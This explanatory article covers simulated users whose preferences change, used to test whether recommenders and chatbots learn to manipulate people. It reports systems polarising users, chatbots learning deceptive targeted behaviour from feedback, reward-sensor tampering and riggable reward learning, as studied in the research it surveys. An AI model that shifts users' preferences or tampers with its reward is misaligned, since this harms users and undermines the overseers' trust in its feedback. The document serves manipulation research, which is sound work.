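# Simulated Users with Changing Preferences as Tests for Manipulation by AI Systems

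## What is a simulated user with changing preferences, and why test AI systems on one?

A simulated user is a computer program that stands in for a person while researchers train or test an AI system. The AI system shows the program something, such as a list of videos or a chat message, and the program responds with a click, a rating or a reply. In the simplest versions, the user's tastes stay fixed. A simulated user with changing preferences has an internal state (tastes, beliefs, habits, mood) that shifts in response to what the AI system does. Researchers build such users to check for a particular failure, in which a system rewarded based on people's responses learns to change the people instead of serving them.

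Suppose a company scores its recommender system, the software that orders a news feed or picks the next video, on how well it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that the recommender can raise its score by predicting better or by shifting its audience so that the clicks become easier to predict. Similarly, a chatbot trained on users' approval can raise its score by giving better answers or by shifting its users so that their approval is easier to win. In simulations, both kinds of system have raised their scores in the second way. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a recommender that polarised its simulated users early so that its later political recommendations would succeed more often. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing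 LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) describes chatbots that learned harmful, targeted behaviour from simulated feedback.

### The parts of a simulated user

In each round, the system picks an item, the user responds, and the response is converted into a number called the reward, often 1 for a click and 0 for no click. The item may also slightly change the user's preferences before the system picks again.

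Running this loop on a computer requires a description of the user. *RECSIM* (Ie, Hsu and colleagues, 2019), a Google toolkit for building artificial recommendation settings, divides that description into parts that most later work also uses in some form. The first is the user's starting state, which the program draws at random from a range of possible people. It includes traits such as interests, current satisfaction, demographics and the time the person has to spend.

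A simulated user also needs a choice model, the rule that turns the user's current preferences and the options on the screen into a response. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) uses a common one. Each user has a list of numbers for tastes, and each item has a matching list for its content. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products gives the item's value to that user. When items are equally common, the user picks each one with probability proportional to exp(β × value), a rule economists call the conditional logit. The constant β sets how consistent the user is. If one item has a value of 1 and the other 0, a user with β = 1 picks the better item 73% of the time, and a user with β = 4 picks it 98% of the time.

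A rule separate from the choice model, called the preference dynamics, determines how the user's internal state changes from one step to the next. After a video about chess, for example, the user's interest in chess might go up a little, or down if the video was poor. Nearly everything of interest in this kind of test depends on this rule, and it is the part that researchers know least about in real people.

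A designer must also decide what the system can observe. Usually it can observe users' clicks but not their tastes, and clicks are a noisy signal of taste. Ie and colleagues give the example of a listener who turns off a recommended song. Perhaps she disliked it, or perhaps someone rang her doorbell. Finally, the designer must decide what the system is rewarded for. Most recommender simulations use some measure of engagement, such as clicks, because companies can measure it.

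A simulated user doesn't require equations. In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?* (2026), a large language model plays each user. At each step it receives a written profile, a memory of earlier steps and a list of items, and it chooses an item from the list. The starting state is a first-person psychological profile, which a language model writes from a real customer's past records. The simulated user also has a second profile, which it rewrites at intervals by "reflecting" on what it has consumed. All the parts are still present, but the choice model and the preference dynamics are inside a language model, so nobody can write them down as a formula.

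### How a system learns from the loop

The usual training method is reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a reward after each one, and gradually shifts toward the actions that led to higher total reward. It ends up with a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next recommendation or message based on what the system has observed so far.

Researchers model the task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines an MDP as a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward function, and a discount factor between 0 and 1 that sets the weight of later rewards. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's MDP for a media recommender, the state records how recent recommendations performed, for instance the number of clicks in each content category over the last hour, six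 hours and day. An action is recommending an article or a bundle of articles, and the reward comes from engagement.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A record of clicks rarely satisfies this assumption, because the user's next response also depends on tastes that the record leaves out. When the system sees only part of the state, the problem becomes a partially observed MDP, and the policy has to rely on the history of what the system has observed.

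The horizon is the number of future steps whose reward the policy is trained to maximise. A policy with a horizon of one is myopic, meaning it is trained to maximise only the immediate reward, regardless of how its choice affects the user afterwards.

### A worked example

An example with two items and one user shows why the horizon matters. The user clicks a pleasing item with probability 0.4. She initially clicks a steering item with probability only 0.1. Seeing the steering item once changes her preferences, whether or not she clicks it, and from then on she clicks it with probability 0.6. Her probability of clicking the pleasing item stays at 0.4.

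Over H steps, a system that always shows the pleasing item gets 0.4H clicks on average, while one that always shows the steering item gets 0.1 + 0.6(H − 1).

| Steps (H) | Pleasing item | Steering item |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 5.5 |

The first time the system shows the steering item, it gets 0.3 fewer clicks than it would with the pleasing item. Each later showing gets 0.2 more, so steering produces more clicks in total only if there are at least three steps, and its lead grows with each step after that. When there are enough steps for steering to come out ahead, the system gets the most clicks by starting at once.

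Using a discount factor, usually written γ, gives the same answer. *Bridging Control, Inference, Transport, and Thermodynamics* (2026) describes discounting as a probability of 1 − γ, at every step, that the process ends permanently. In this example, the user might close the app at any step and never return. Steering then scores higher whenever γ is above 0.6, meaning that the average visit is longer than 2.5 steps.

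A myopic policy is safe here only for a user who has never seen the steering item. For her, 0.4 beats 0.1, so the policy doesn't show it. If a single random showing during training has already changed her preferences, 0.6 beats 0.4, and a myopic policy that detects the change will also keep showing the steering item, even though it had no incentive to cause the change.

Making a learner myopic can also be difficult. When Krueger and colleagues set the discount factor to 0 in a small test game, some algorithms still learned the long-run strategy. One cause was an outer layer of automatic tuning, which repeatedly replaced the worst-performing learners with copies of the best. This layer could select for effects that no individual learner was supposed to take into account.

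### When influence counts as manipulation

So far the example shows influence, meaning any effect of the system on the user's internal state, good or bad. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) argue that whether influence is manipulation depends on how it works. Rational persuasion gives people relevant facts and reasons and leaves them free to weigh these up. Manipulation bypasses or weakens their ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues consider this a harm in itself, whatever the outcome. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) uses a similar distinction and adds that researchers disagree about how to apply it.

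*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) sorts definitions of manipulation by four questions: whether the system had an incentive to influence the person, whether it acted with something like intent, whether the person was unaware of the influence, and whether it harmed them. Simulations are best suited to the question about incentives. A system has an incentive to manipulate when it would earn more reward by changing the user in ways the user would not endorse than by leaving the user unchanged. This incentive depends on the reward and the user together, so it can exist before any training. A trained system may still not act on it, because it has too little data or capacity or gets stuck on another strategy. So when a test shows no manipulation, the incentive may have been absent, or the system may have failed to learn to exploit it.

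The main difficulty is the phrase "would not endorse". The steering item in the example could be a conspiracy video that turns the user into a conspiracy enthusiast, or an algebra problem that is tedious at first and enjoyable once the user has learned how to do it. The probabilities and the best policy are the same in both cases, but most people would object only to the video. Carroll, Chan and colleagues make the same point about software that picks the order of maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not try to change its students. Measuring how far the user's preferences moved does not distinguish these cases. Measuring engagement is worse, because a system could completely overwrite a person's preferences and still score well as long as the person kept clicking.

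A test therefore needs both a measure of change and a standard for which changes are unwanted. One crude standard is to judge everything by the user's starting preferences. In the example, every showing of the steering item then counts as 0.1, even if the changed user clicks on it eagerly, so steering loses at any horizon, but unfortunately the algebra problem loses too. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues tried this standard in 2022, along with a second one based on how the user's preferences would have drifted under a recommender that picked items at random. They call such reference paths "safe shifts" and treat a large departure from them as a reason to look closer, without claiming that every departure is bad.

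The random recommender is a better baseline than a frozen user, since people change anyway. But it still depends on a judgement about what life without the system would look like, and a user left to drift might become more polarised on their own. A deeper difficulty is deciding which preferences count when a person's preferences change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a woman called Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests she makes for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order her something like a burger. Either the earlier or the later Alice could reasonably claim that her preferences are the ones that count. An ordinary MDP has a single fixed reward function, so it can't represent this disagreement. The paper therefore proposes the dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP),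 in which the person's reward function can change.

### Why researchers simulate

One reason to test on simulated users is that nobody can read a real person's preferences directly, even with the enormous records companies hold of what people clicked. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who have each clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender can't tell them apart until it offers both of them an article on federal politics. Asking people what they want helps only somewhat, since they misreport their preferences and the wording of the question sways them. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) adds that once a recommender keeps retraining on its own users, it becomes hard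 to tell whether it has learned about them, whether they have changed by themselves, or whether it has taught them to behave in ways that suit its objective. In a simulation, the researcher specifies the users' preferences and can check them directly.

Old records also can't directly show how the same people would have developed under a different policy. A dataset such as MovieLens, a standard collection of film ratings, contains people's reactions to what they saw under the system running at the time. This gap is largest for policies with a long horizon, which matter most for manipulation. Most of the data comes from systems built for immediate clicks, and a long-horizon policy would choose quite different sequences of items.

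Testing a new policy on real people risks harming them, because a system that learns by trial and error has to try harmful influence to discover that it is rewarded. Akbulut and colleagues say that inducing real harm in human experiments is not defensible. Within that limit, they ran nine supervised studies with 10,101 participants in the US, the UK and India. Some participants chatted with Google's Gemini 3 Pro about public policy, finance or health, while a control group read information cards on the same topics, and the researchers debriefed everyone afterwards. The model did shift beliefs and behaviour, but these were short conversations with an already trained model, and the experimenters deliberately kept the stakes low. Such studies can't show what a recommender would do to someone over a year, and some effects are that slow. Ie and colleagues cite evidence that the quality and number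 of adverts change how people respond to adverts over months.

A University of Zurich group skipped these precautions when it secretly ran AI bots on r/changemyview, a Reddit debate forum with 3.8 million users, to study how AI changes opinions. The experiment became public in April 2025. 404 Media reported in *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* that the bots' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Reddit called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", according to Ho (2025) in the Washington Post article *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum*.

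The main drawback of simulation is its limited realism. Carroll, Chan and colleagues compared the difficulties of each kind of manipulation study. They rated ethics, long time spans and the measurement of change as severe problems for laboratory studies on people but slight ones for laboratory simulations. They rated realism as a severe problem for both, and consider it especially acute when the simulated party is the one being manipulated, because the researcher then has to model how a mind changes.

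How much this matters depends on the purpose of the test. *Measuring Recommender System Effects with Simulated Users* (2021) argues that building a realistic user is at least as hard as building a good recommender, and that deliberately artificial users can still probe extreme cases. Krueger and colleagues use even more artificial environments, which they call unit tests after the small checks that programmers run on individual pieces of code. These environments are so simple that a learner able to respond to an incentive almost certainly will. The two-item example above would make a reasonable unit test. If an algorithm steers the user there, that is good evidence about the algorithm, but not evidence that real people's preferences would shift from 0.1 to 0.6. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit to their own, more elaborate users, since they chose the set-up so that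 a system trained over a long horizon would act on its incentive to manipulate.

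## How is the problem written down when the user's reward can change?

The dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP) that Carroll and colleagues proposed in 2024 has five parts:

- **S**, a set of states, covering whatever matters outside the user's head, such as what is on the screen.
- **Θ** (theta), a set of reward parameters. Each θ is one condition the user's mind can be in, including any preferences, beliefs and emotions that affect how the user rates things.
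- **A**, a set of actions.
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the user's mind moves to θ′, given where both are now and what the system does. The preference dynamics are the θ′ half of this rule.
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)**, a family of reward functions, one for each θ.

Every reward function in the family assigns a value to any step, including steps at which the user was in a different frame of mind. In the earlier example of Alice and the burger, the health-conscious Alice can judge what the assistant does once she craves burgers, and the later Alice can judge how it treated her earlier self.

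Carroll and colleagues take R_θ to be the reward that the best available reward-learning method would infer from a person in condition θ. Current methods can't cleanly separate a preference from a passing mood or a false belief, so a DR-MDP may represent a person's reward as having changed when the person is only hungry.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

The paper's main example has a user called Bob and a system with two actions. It can show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist at the next step, or it can do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. Bob's two possible selves rate the actions like this:

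| Action | Natural Bob | Conspiracy theorist Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | +10 | −100 |
| Show conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him this content, even if he becomes a conspiracy theorist, while the other Bob wants the system always to show it, even when he no longer believes. No policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues call a DR-MDP normatively ambiguous when no policy is optimal under every reward function the user could come to have.

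Suppose the system runs for H steps and scores each step by the rating Bob gives at the time. Doing nothing scores 10H in total. Showing conspiracy theories at every step scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later step, for a total of 100(H − 2). Over two steps, showing them scores 0 and doing nothing scores 20. Over three steps, the totals are 100 and 30, and influencing Bob still scores higher at any longer horizon.

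### Why it doesn't help to put Bob's mind in the state

Even if the designer writes the problem as an ordinary MDP, with Bob's mind as part of the state and a single reward function that depends on it, they must still choose a reward for the step at which natural Bob sees the content and becomes a conspiracy theorist. The obvious choice is −100, the rating Bob gives as he is at the start of the step. Making that choice at every step gives exactly the sum above, so the designer has adopted, perhaps without noticing, an objective that rewards converting Bob. If the designer leaves the number open, the original question remains unanswered.

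Carroll and colleagues also prove that once someone has picked a rule for scoring whole histories, an ordinary MDP can represent it if the state stores the entire history and the system receives the score at the end. A large enough MDP can therefore describe any goal that a DR-MDP can. The advantage of a DR-MDP is that the designer has to state explicitly whose evaluation counts.

The mathematics doesn't settle that choice, just as it didn't separate the conspiracy video from the algebra problem earlier. Carroll and colleagues pair Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her couch while an AI personal trainer decides whether to nudge her to work out. She welcomes nudges only once she is energised. The numbers in her case are identical to those in Bob's, yet plenty of people would want the trainer to nudge her. One could reasonably object that the description is incomplete and that the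 rewards should reflect whatever separates the two cases. But someone would then have to get that information from real people, which Carroll and colleagues expect to be very hard.

### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of choosing whose evaluation counts. The last column of the table assumes that Bob starts in his natural state.

| Objective | How it scores a policy | Best policy for Bob |
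|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step by the user's reward function at that step | Convert him, if there are at least three steps |
| Final reward | All steps by the user's reward function at the end | Convert him, even with one step |
| Initial reward | All steps by the user's reward function at the start | Do nothing |
| Natural shifts reward | Each step by the reward functions the user would have had without the system | Do nothing |
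| Constrained real-time reward | As real-time reward, but the policy may not alter how the user's reward function evolves | Do nothing |
| Myopic reward | Only the current step, by the current reward function | Do nothing |
| Privileged reward | All steps by one reward function that the designer picks | Depends on the pick |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self must rate the policy at least as highly as inaction, and no other such policy may be better for one self and no worse for the rest | Do nothing |

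Real-time and final reward both directly reward the system for influencing the user. Final reward is the more extreme because Bob, after his conversion, rates that conversion at +100. Carroll and colleagues think real-time reward most closely matches recommenders that learn from clicks by reinforcement learning. They liken final reward to the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback, in which people judge a response after reading it. These comparisons rest on simplifying assumptions, such as that the system can infer the user's state of mind from what it observes.

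Someone could defend real-time reward by arguing that, if the numbers are right, Bob gains more from the conversion than he loses. This works only if the two Bobs' ratings are on the same scale. If they were voting with their ratings, natural Bob could block the conversion by reporting −100,000 instead of −100, the other Bob could raise his own number in reply, and they could continue indefinitely.

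Influencing the user is harder to defend in another of the paper's examples. The user's original self rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, while the influenced self rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. Both selves prefer inaction at every step, but over ten steps, constant inaction earns 50, while influencing the user for nine steps and then stopping earns 185. A defender can still say that the influenced user is happier, but that means overruling both selves' preference for inaction.

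Using the initial reward avoids this problem but creates another, which Carroll and colleagues call reward lock-in. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns his preferences, the best policy keeps him one. If he drifts back to his natural state by chance, the system converts him again. Retraining on new feedback may not help, because while he is locked in, Bob can repeat that he likes things as they are. The same could happen to a therapy chatbot user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought when the system learns what the user wants.

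Scoring by the user's initial preferences also does not guarantee that the system leaves those preferences alone. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, although he would come to dislike the life. Under initial reward, the assistant pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he later rates each step at −10. Natural shifts reward has the same result.

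The two objectives that Carroll and colleagues devised are much more cautious. Constrained real-time reward recommends inaction in all five of the paper's main worked examples, and ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") does so in four. ParetoUD permits influence that every possible version of the user welcomes. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and all three possible Taylors agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the system may push Taylor either way. But the system may not nudge Diana off the couch, and many useful tutors and coaches would probably fail the same test.

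The natural shifts reward objective and these two cautious objectives also need a definition of inaction. Inaction is hard to define for a recommender because it has to show something. In an example about clickbait, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction and admit that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

### What the horizon does to the incentive

Carroll and colleagues say that a policy influences the user's reward if the reward function changes differently than it would if the system did nothing. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the reward, even as a side effect. Earlier researchers disagreed about whether a shorter horizon removes such incentives. Carroll and colleagues answer that a longer horizon has three separate effects, which can oppose each other.

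More steps make more kinds of influence possible, since some take a long time to carry out. They also leave more time to make up for reward lost at the start, as with Bob. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this second effect for users with two possible reward functions, where the change is permanent and nothing is random. If the long-run average reward after the change is higher than the best available without it, real-time reward makes influence optimal at every sufficiently long horizon, because the later gains outweigh any initial loss.

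The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon also makes the recommender account for delayed harms. Clickbait brings a higher reward than news the first time it is shown but leaves the user disillusioned, so a myopic recommender shows it and one that plans further ahead mostly doesn't. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason. The danger is that when a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, addicting users can then increase the recommender's reward.

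Influencing the user sometimes earns more reward than doing nothing only at intermediate horizons. In one of the paper's constructed cases, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 at each step. Influence gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9 at the third, falling by one at each step after that. Influence earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps, so a test at a single horizon could easily miss it.

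A recommender can also optimize over a long horizon without anyone intending it. Suppose it always picks the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session, as YouTube's did in 2016. It chooses one video at a time, but the prediction depends on what the user and the recommender do afterwards. If the company keeps retraining the predictor on data from the latest version of the recommender, each round amounts to a step of policy iteration, a standard reinforcement learning method. With accurate enough predictions, the recommender ends up with the policy that maximizes watch time over the whole session.

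### Corrupted and steerable rewards

In earlier models related to the DR-MDP, the system's actions corrupt the feedback or steer what the system learns from it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna et al., 2017) defined the corrupt-reward MDP, which adds a corruption function to an ordinary MDP. This function turns the true reward in each state into the reward that the system observes. In one of the paper's examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum score.

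They proved that if the reward can be corrupted in any way, no learner can do well in general. Every policy's worst-case shortfall in true reward is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The proof pairs each world with a mirror image in which good states are bad and the corruption is reversed to match. Both worlds produce identical observations, so a policy loses in one whatever it gains in the other. The robot can't tell whether the faulty reward is the one for the shower or the one for baking cakes. A system that gets high ratings from a user it has changed is in much the same position, unless its designer makes an assumption about which ratings to trust.

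Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019) made one such assumption in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*. They showed that the problem becomes solvable if the corruption is "spiky" enough, meaning roughly that corrupt rewards stand out from those of nearby states. Their algorithm found the corrupt states in two small grid worlds. A user whose tastes drift a little every day would probably not produce such spikes.

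In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), the system doesn't know its reward function and learns it while acting. The running example is a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child determines the answer by choosing whom to ask. Armstrong and colleagues call this process riggable. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either one reveals the answer without affecting it, and the process is uninfluenceable.

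In a middle case, the system's actions don't change the expected result but can still affect which result it gets. Suppose a coin toss decides which colour a chess program plays, and the program is rewarded if that colour wins. Before the toss, the program can swap the two rewards. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but after a swap the program is rewarded for losing, which is much easier than winning.

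A riggable learner can expect a high reward from actions whose true reward is low. In a grid-world version of the career example, one learner knows that both parents would say "doctor". It avoids asking, stays officially undecided and heads for the banker's money. It expects a reward of 4.9, but the true reward is −0.1, and going straight for the doctor's stethoscope would have earned 0.9. To prevent this, Armstrong and colleagues define the reward by what the parent would have said under a fixed default policy, which the learner's actions can't affect. Natural shifts reward applies a similar idea to users, and Derek's case shows the limits of doing so.

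*REALab* (Kumar, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), from DeepMind, simulates reward corruption physically. An agent collects apples in a 3D room, and its reward is stored as the distance between two blocks that it can push. According to *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), which ran experiments on the platform, moving one block corrupts only the next reading, while moving the other corrupts every reading from then on. Kumar and colleagues intend the blocks to stand for a human supervisor and that person's preferences, so the blocks are in effect a very crude simulated user that the agent can influence by pushing.

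For a personal assistant, Kumar and colleagues define the true reward as the user's satisfaction according to idealised preferences from before any manipulation. In DR-MDP terms, this is a privileged reward. It makes tampering easy to measure, but only because the designer has already decided which version of the user's preferences is right. The later paper *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) also defines a single ground-truth reward function. It studies how to influence people so that the preferences they express fit the model a training method assumes.

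### Where the user enters the equations

Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that manipulating a recommender's users, which they call user tampering, is transition tampering rather than reward tampering, even though the users decide what gets rewarded. The recommender's reward function is an explicit formula, such as one point per click, and no recommendation alters it. The user's hidden tastes affect whether a click happens, so they belong to the transition function. When a recommendation changes those tastes, it changes the user's later clicks and therefore the reward the recommender earns.

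A DR-MDP can also describe this user. In the earlier example of the steering item, a click is always worth 1, but the item's average reward is 0.1 under one θ and 0.6 under the other. The distinction still matters for remedies, because a safeguard that prevents changes to the reward formula has no effect when the formula is already fixed.

Several remedies for reward tampering also rely on a condition called uninformativity, meaning that the hidden quantity doesn't affect the next state the system observes. Kasirzadeh and Evans point out that a recommender can't meet this condition, because its state is a record of clicks, and clicks depend on the user's tastes. Without that record, the system couldn't learn which recommendations work. Recommenders therefore can't use three kinds of remedy, including counterfactual ones like Armstrong and colleagues'.

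A fourth remedy could work in principle. The designer builds an explicit model of the user's tastes and rewards the system for the engagement this model predicts, whatever the user actually does. The system then gains nothing by changing the user. But if the user independently becomes interested in politics, the model is out of date and the recommender keeps neglecting the subject, which is lock-in again. Updating the model from the user's clicks would fix this, but it would also restore the incentive to change the user, unless someone can tell natural changes from those the system caused.

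In a simulation, researchers can check whether a trained system exploits the effect of its recommendations on the user's later preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans compare the system's policy with the one that the same training would have produced without that effect. If the two policies ever recommend different things in the same state, the system is exploiting user tampering. Researchers can remove the effect from a simulated user with a small change to the preference dynamics, but they can't remove it from real people.

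## Which simulation platforms model a recommender's users over the long term?

Several research groups have published software that simulates users whose state changes over many recommendations. Most wanted to build better recommenders, so testing for manipulation usually requires adding to their software. Google's RecSim, released in 2019, is the clearest example of the basic simulation loop.

### One step of RecSim

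RecSim draws a random user at the start of each session, then repeats the same cycle until the session ends. It sends the recommender the available items and any part of the user's state that the designer has made visible. The recommender returns a slate, the short list of items the user will see. The choice model then samples a response based on the slate and the user's full state, including the hidden parts. RecSim sends the response to the recommender, which can learn from it, and to the user model, which updates the hidden state.

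Items can have hidden features too. In one environment that Ie and colleagues describe, users see a document's topic before choosing it but learn its quality only afterwards. A user can therefore click on a document that turns out to be poor, and change as a result.

### Chocolate and kale

RecSim's best-known environment comes from Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments*. The recommender chooses between "Choc", which is immediately appealing but lowers the user's satisfaction with the service, and "Kale", which is less appealing but raises it. With the values from one of their experiments, the rules are:

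- **Exposure:** p becomes 0.9p + 1 after Kale and 0.9p − 1 after Choc. The 0.9 makes older recommendations fade.
- **Satisfaction:** s = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.25p)), which always lies between 0 and 1.
- **Average engagement:** 8s for Choc and 2s for Kale.

A user who starts at p = 0 has a satisfaction of 0.5. One Choc produces 4 units of engagement on average and moves p to −1, so satisfaction falls to 0.44 and the next Choc produces only 3.5. The table continues the calculation for a recommender that shows only one kind of item.

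| Step | Satisfaction, Choc only | Engagement | Satisfaction, Kale only | Engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 3.50 | 0.56 | 1.12 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 3.07 | 0.62 | 1.23 |
| 4 | 0.34 | 2.69 | 0.66 | 1.33 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 1.42 | 0.82 | 1.64 |
| Long run | 0.08 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.85 |

Kale earns more per step than Choc from step 9 onwards, but its total doesn't overtake Choc's until step 24. A 20-step test would therefore favour Choc, even though Choc was wearing its user out.

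Mixing Kale and Choc earns more than showing only one of them. Repeating two Kales and a Choc earns about 2.86 per step in the long run, with an average satisfaction of about 0.70. Showing only Kale would keep satisfaction at 0.92 but earn a third less. So a recommender rewarded for engagement has a reason to raise the user's satisfaction with Kale and then lower it with Choc. The best policy that Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues computed is similar, showing Kale when satisfaction is low and Choc once it is high enough.

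The user's tastes never change in this environment, though. The RecSim tutorial *Developing an Environment* (2019) describes a version with slates, in which each item has a "kaleness" k between 0 (pure Choc) and 1 (pure Kale). The user picks an item with probability proportional to e^(1 − k). Offered one pure Choc and one pure Kale, the user picks the Choc 73% of the time, however satisfied they are. The environment can therefore show a recommender exploiting a user's patience, but not changing what the user wants.

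The tutorial's printed code also does not match its equations. The code reverses the role of kaleness in the rules for satisfaction and engagement but not in the choice rule, so the simulated users are drawn to the items that raise their satisfaction. A recommender trained on that code would face a much easier conflict than the one the text describes.

Learning the right mix is hard even with correct code, because a single recommendation barely affects satisfaction and the recommender gets only a noisy measure of it. When Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues added such noise, the estimated long-run values of Choc and Kale became almost indistinguishable over most of the range. Making the learner repeat each choice several times in a row improved its results by a factor of up to almost two. This matters for manipulation tests because a standard learner may leave a slow-changing user alone only because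 it can't detect its own influence, and a better learner might manipulate that same user.

RecSim has also been used to simulate users whose interests change with what the recommender shows them. Some topics have better content than others, and users may start out interested in the poor ones. Good content uses up their time budget more slowly, so the recommender gains engagement by moving them towards the better topics. Ie and colleagues report that recommenders trained to plan ahead did this and beat myopic ones, even when the algorithm assumed the wrong rule for how users choose items.

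That is deliberate steering, and it looks benign only because the designers labelled what users are steered toward "high quality". As with the conspiracy video and the algebra problem, a worse label would not change the numbers.

### RecSim NG

RecSim's successor writes the change in interests as an explicit formula. In an example from Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues (2021), in *RecSim NG*, a user's interests are a point S in a space of topics, and each item is a point F with a quality q between −1 and 1. Users tend to choose items close to their interests. After the user consumes an item, the interests move to

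S + λq(F − S) + noise,

where λ sets how impressionable the user is. A good item pulls the user towards it and a bad one pushes the user away. If λq is 0.1, each showing closes a tenth of the gap, so ten showings of the same item leave about 35% of it, ignoring the noise.

RecSim NG's larger addition is to treat the whole simulation as a probability model. Unlike an ordinary simulator, which can only generate histories, it can also calculate how probable an existing history was under given settings, then adjust the settings to make that history more probable. When the data don't include users' interests, as in any real log of clicks, the program alternates between sampling plausible values for them and improving the settings. Google AI's *Flexible, Scalable, Differentiable Simulation of Recommender Systems with RecSim NG* (2021) suggests using the inferred attributes to assess the quality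 of a user's experience.

Mladenov, Hsu and colleagues tested this fitting procedure on artificial data. They generated user histories with one model, hid each user's interests and sensitivity to changes in quality, and recovered the correct parameters with a second model. This shows that the procedure works when the model is right. The task was also fairly easy, because users' interests stayed fixed and the learner could see their satisfaction. Fitting such models to real logs, as researchers have done with YouTube Music, is a harder test.

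Another of their experiments shows that users' behaviour can change while their interests stay fixed. It simulated 2,000 users with fixed interests and 80 content providers, who produced more when people consumed their work and less when people ignored it. A myopic recommender neglected the less popular providers, so they produced less, which left users with niche interests worse off. Average user benefit over 300 periods was 130.77, against 161.34 for a recommender that gave neglected providers a moderate boost. A researcher who saw only the clicks under the myopic recommender might mistake the narrower supply of content for a narrowing of people's tastes.

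### SARDINE, KuaiSim and T-RECS

Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues (2024), in *SARDINE*, describe a simulator with separate switches for the different ways a user can change. In its standard set-up there are 1,000 items and ten topics, and each session lasts 100 steps. The chance of a click depends on how well an item matches the user's tastes and how far down the slate it appears. With the influence switch on, each step with a click updates the tastes to

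0.95 × old tastes + 0.05 × average of the clicked items.

If the user keeps clicking items with the same content, the original tastes make up less than half of the mixture after 14 steps. Users drift towards whatever they click regardless of its quality, whereas in RecSim NG quality affects the drift. Another switch adds boredom, which makes a user stop clicking on anything for a while after too many recent clicks on one topic.

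With boredom and influence both switched on and one item shown at a time, a recommender that knew the user's current tastes exactly and always showed the best match got about 50 clicks out of a possible 100. The user was bored for the other half of the session. A reinforcement learning method called soft actor-critic (SAC) got about 70 by varying its recommendations. Deffayet and colleagues included boredom and influence to reward planning ahead, so the result is only weak evidence of how often planning ahead would increase clicks from real people.

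The learners also had little incentive to exploit their influence on users' tastes. They used a discount factor of 0.8, which gives a click 14 steps ahead only about 4% of the weight of an immediate one. Rewards that came after a user's tastes had shifted halfway would have counted for little. Someone testing for manipulation on SARDINE would want a discount factor much closer to 1.

SARDINE can show the recommender the user's true tastes or only the slates, clicks and recent topics. Hiding the tastes made the task much harder. In the slate environment with boredom and influence, neither of the two learners tested with hidden tastes beat the short-sighted recommender that could see the tastes. For an audit, it is best to hide the tastes from the recommender and have the researcher record them.

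KuaiSim (2023) focuses more on whether users stay. It models when they leave a session, how soon they return and their immediate feedback on items, with responses learned from logs of the Chinese short-video app Kuaishou. T-RECS (2021) is a tool for studying the social effects of recommenders. It can simulate users whose preferences drift towards the items they consume, as well as the people who create those items.

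### Users played by language models

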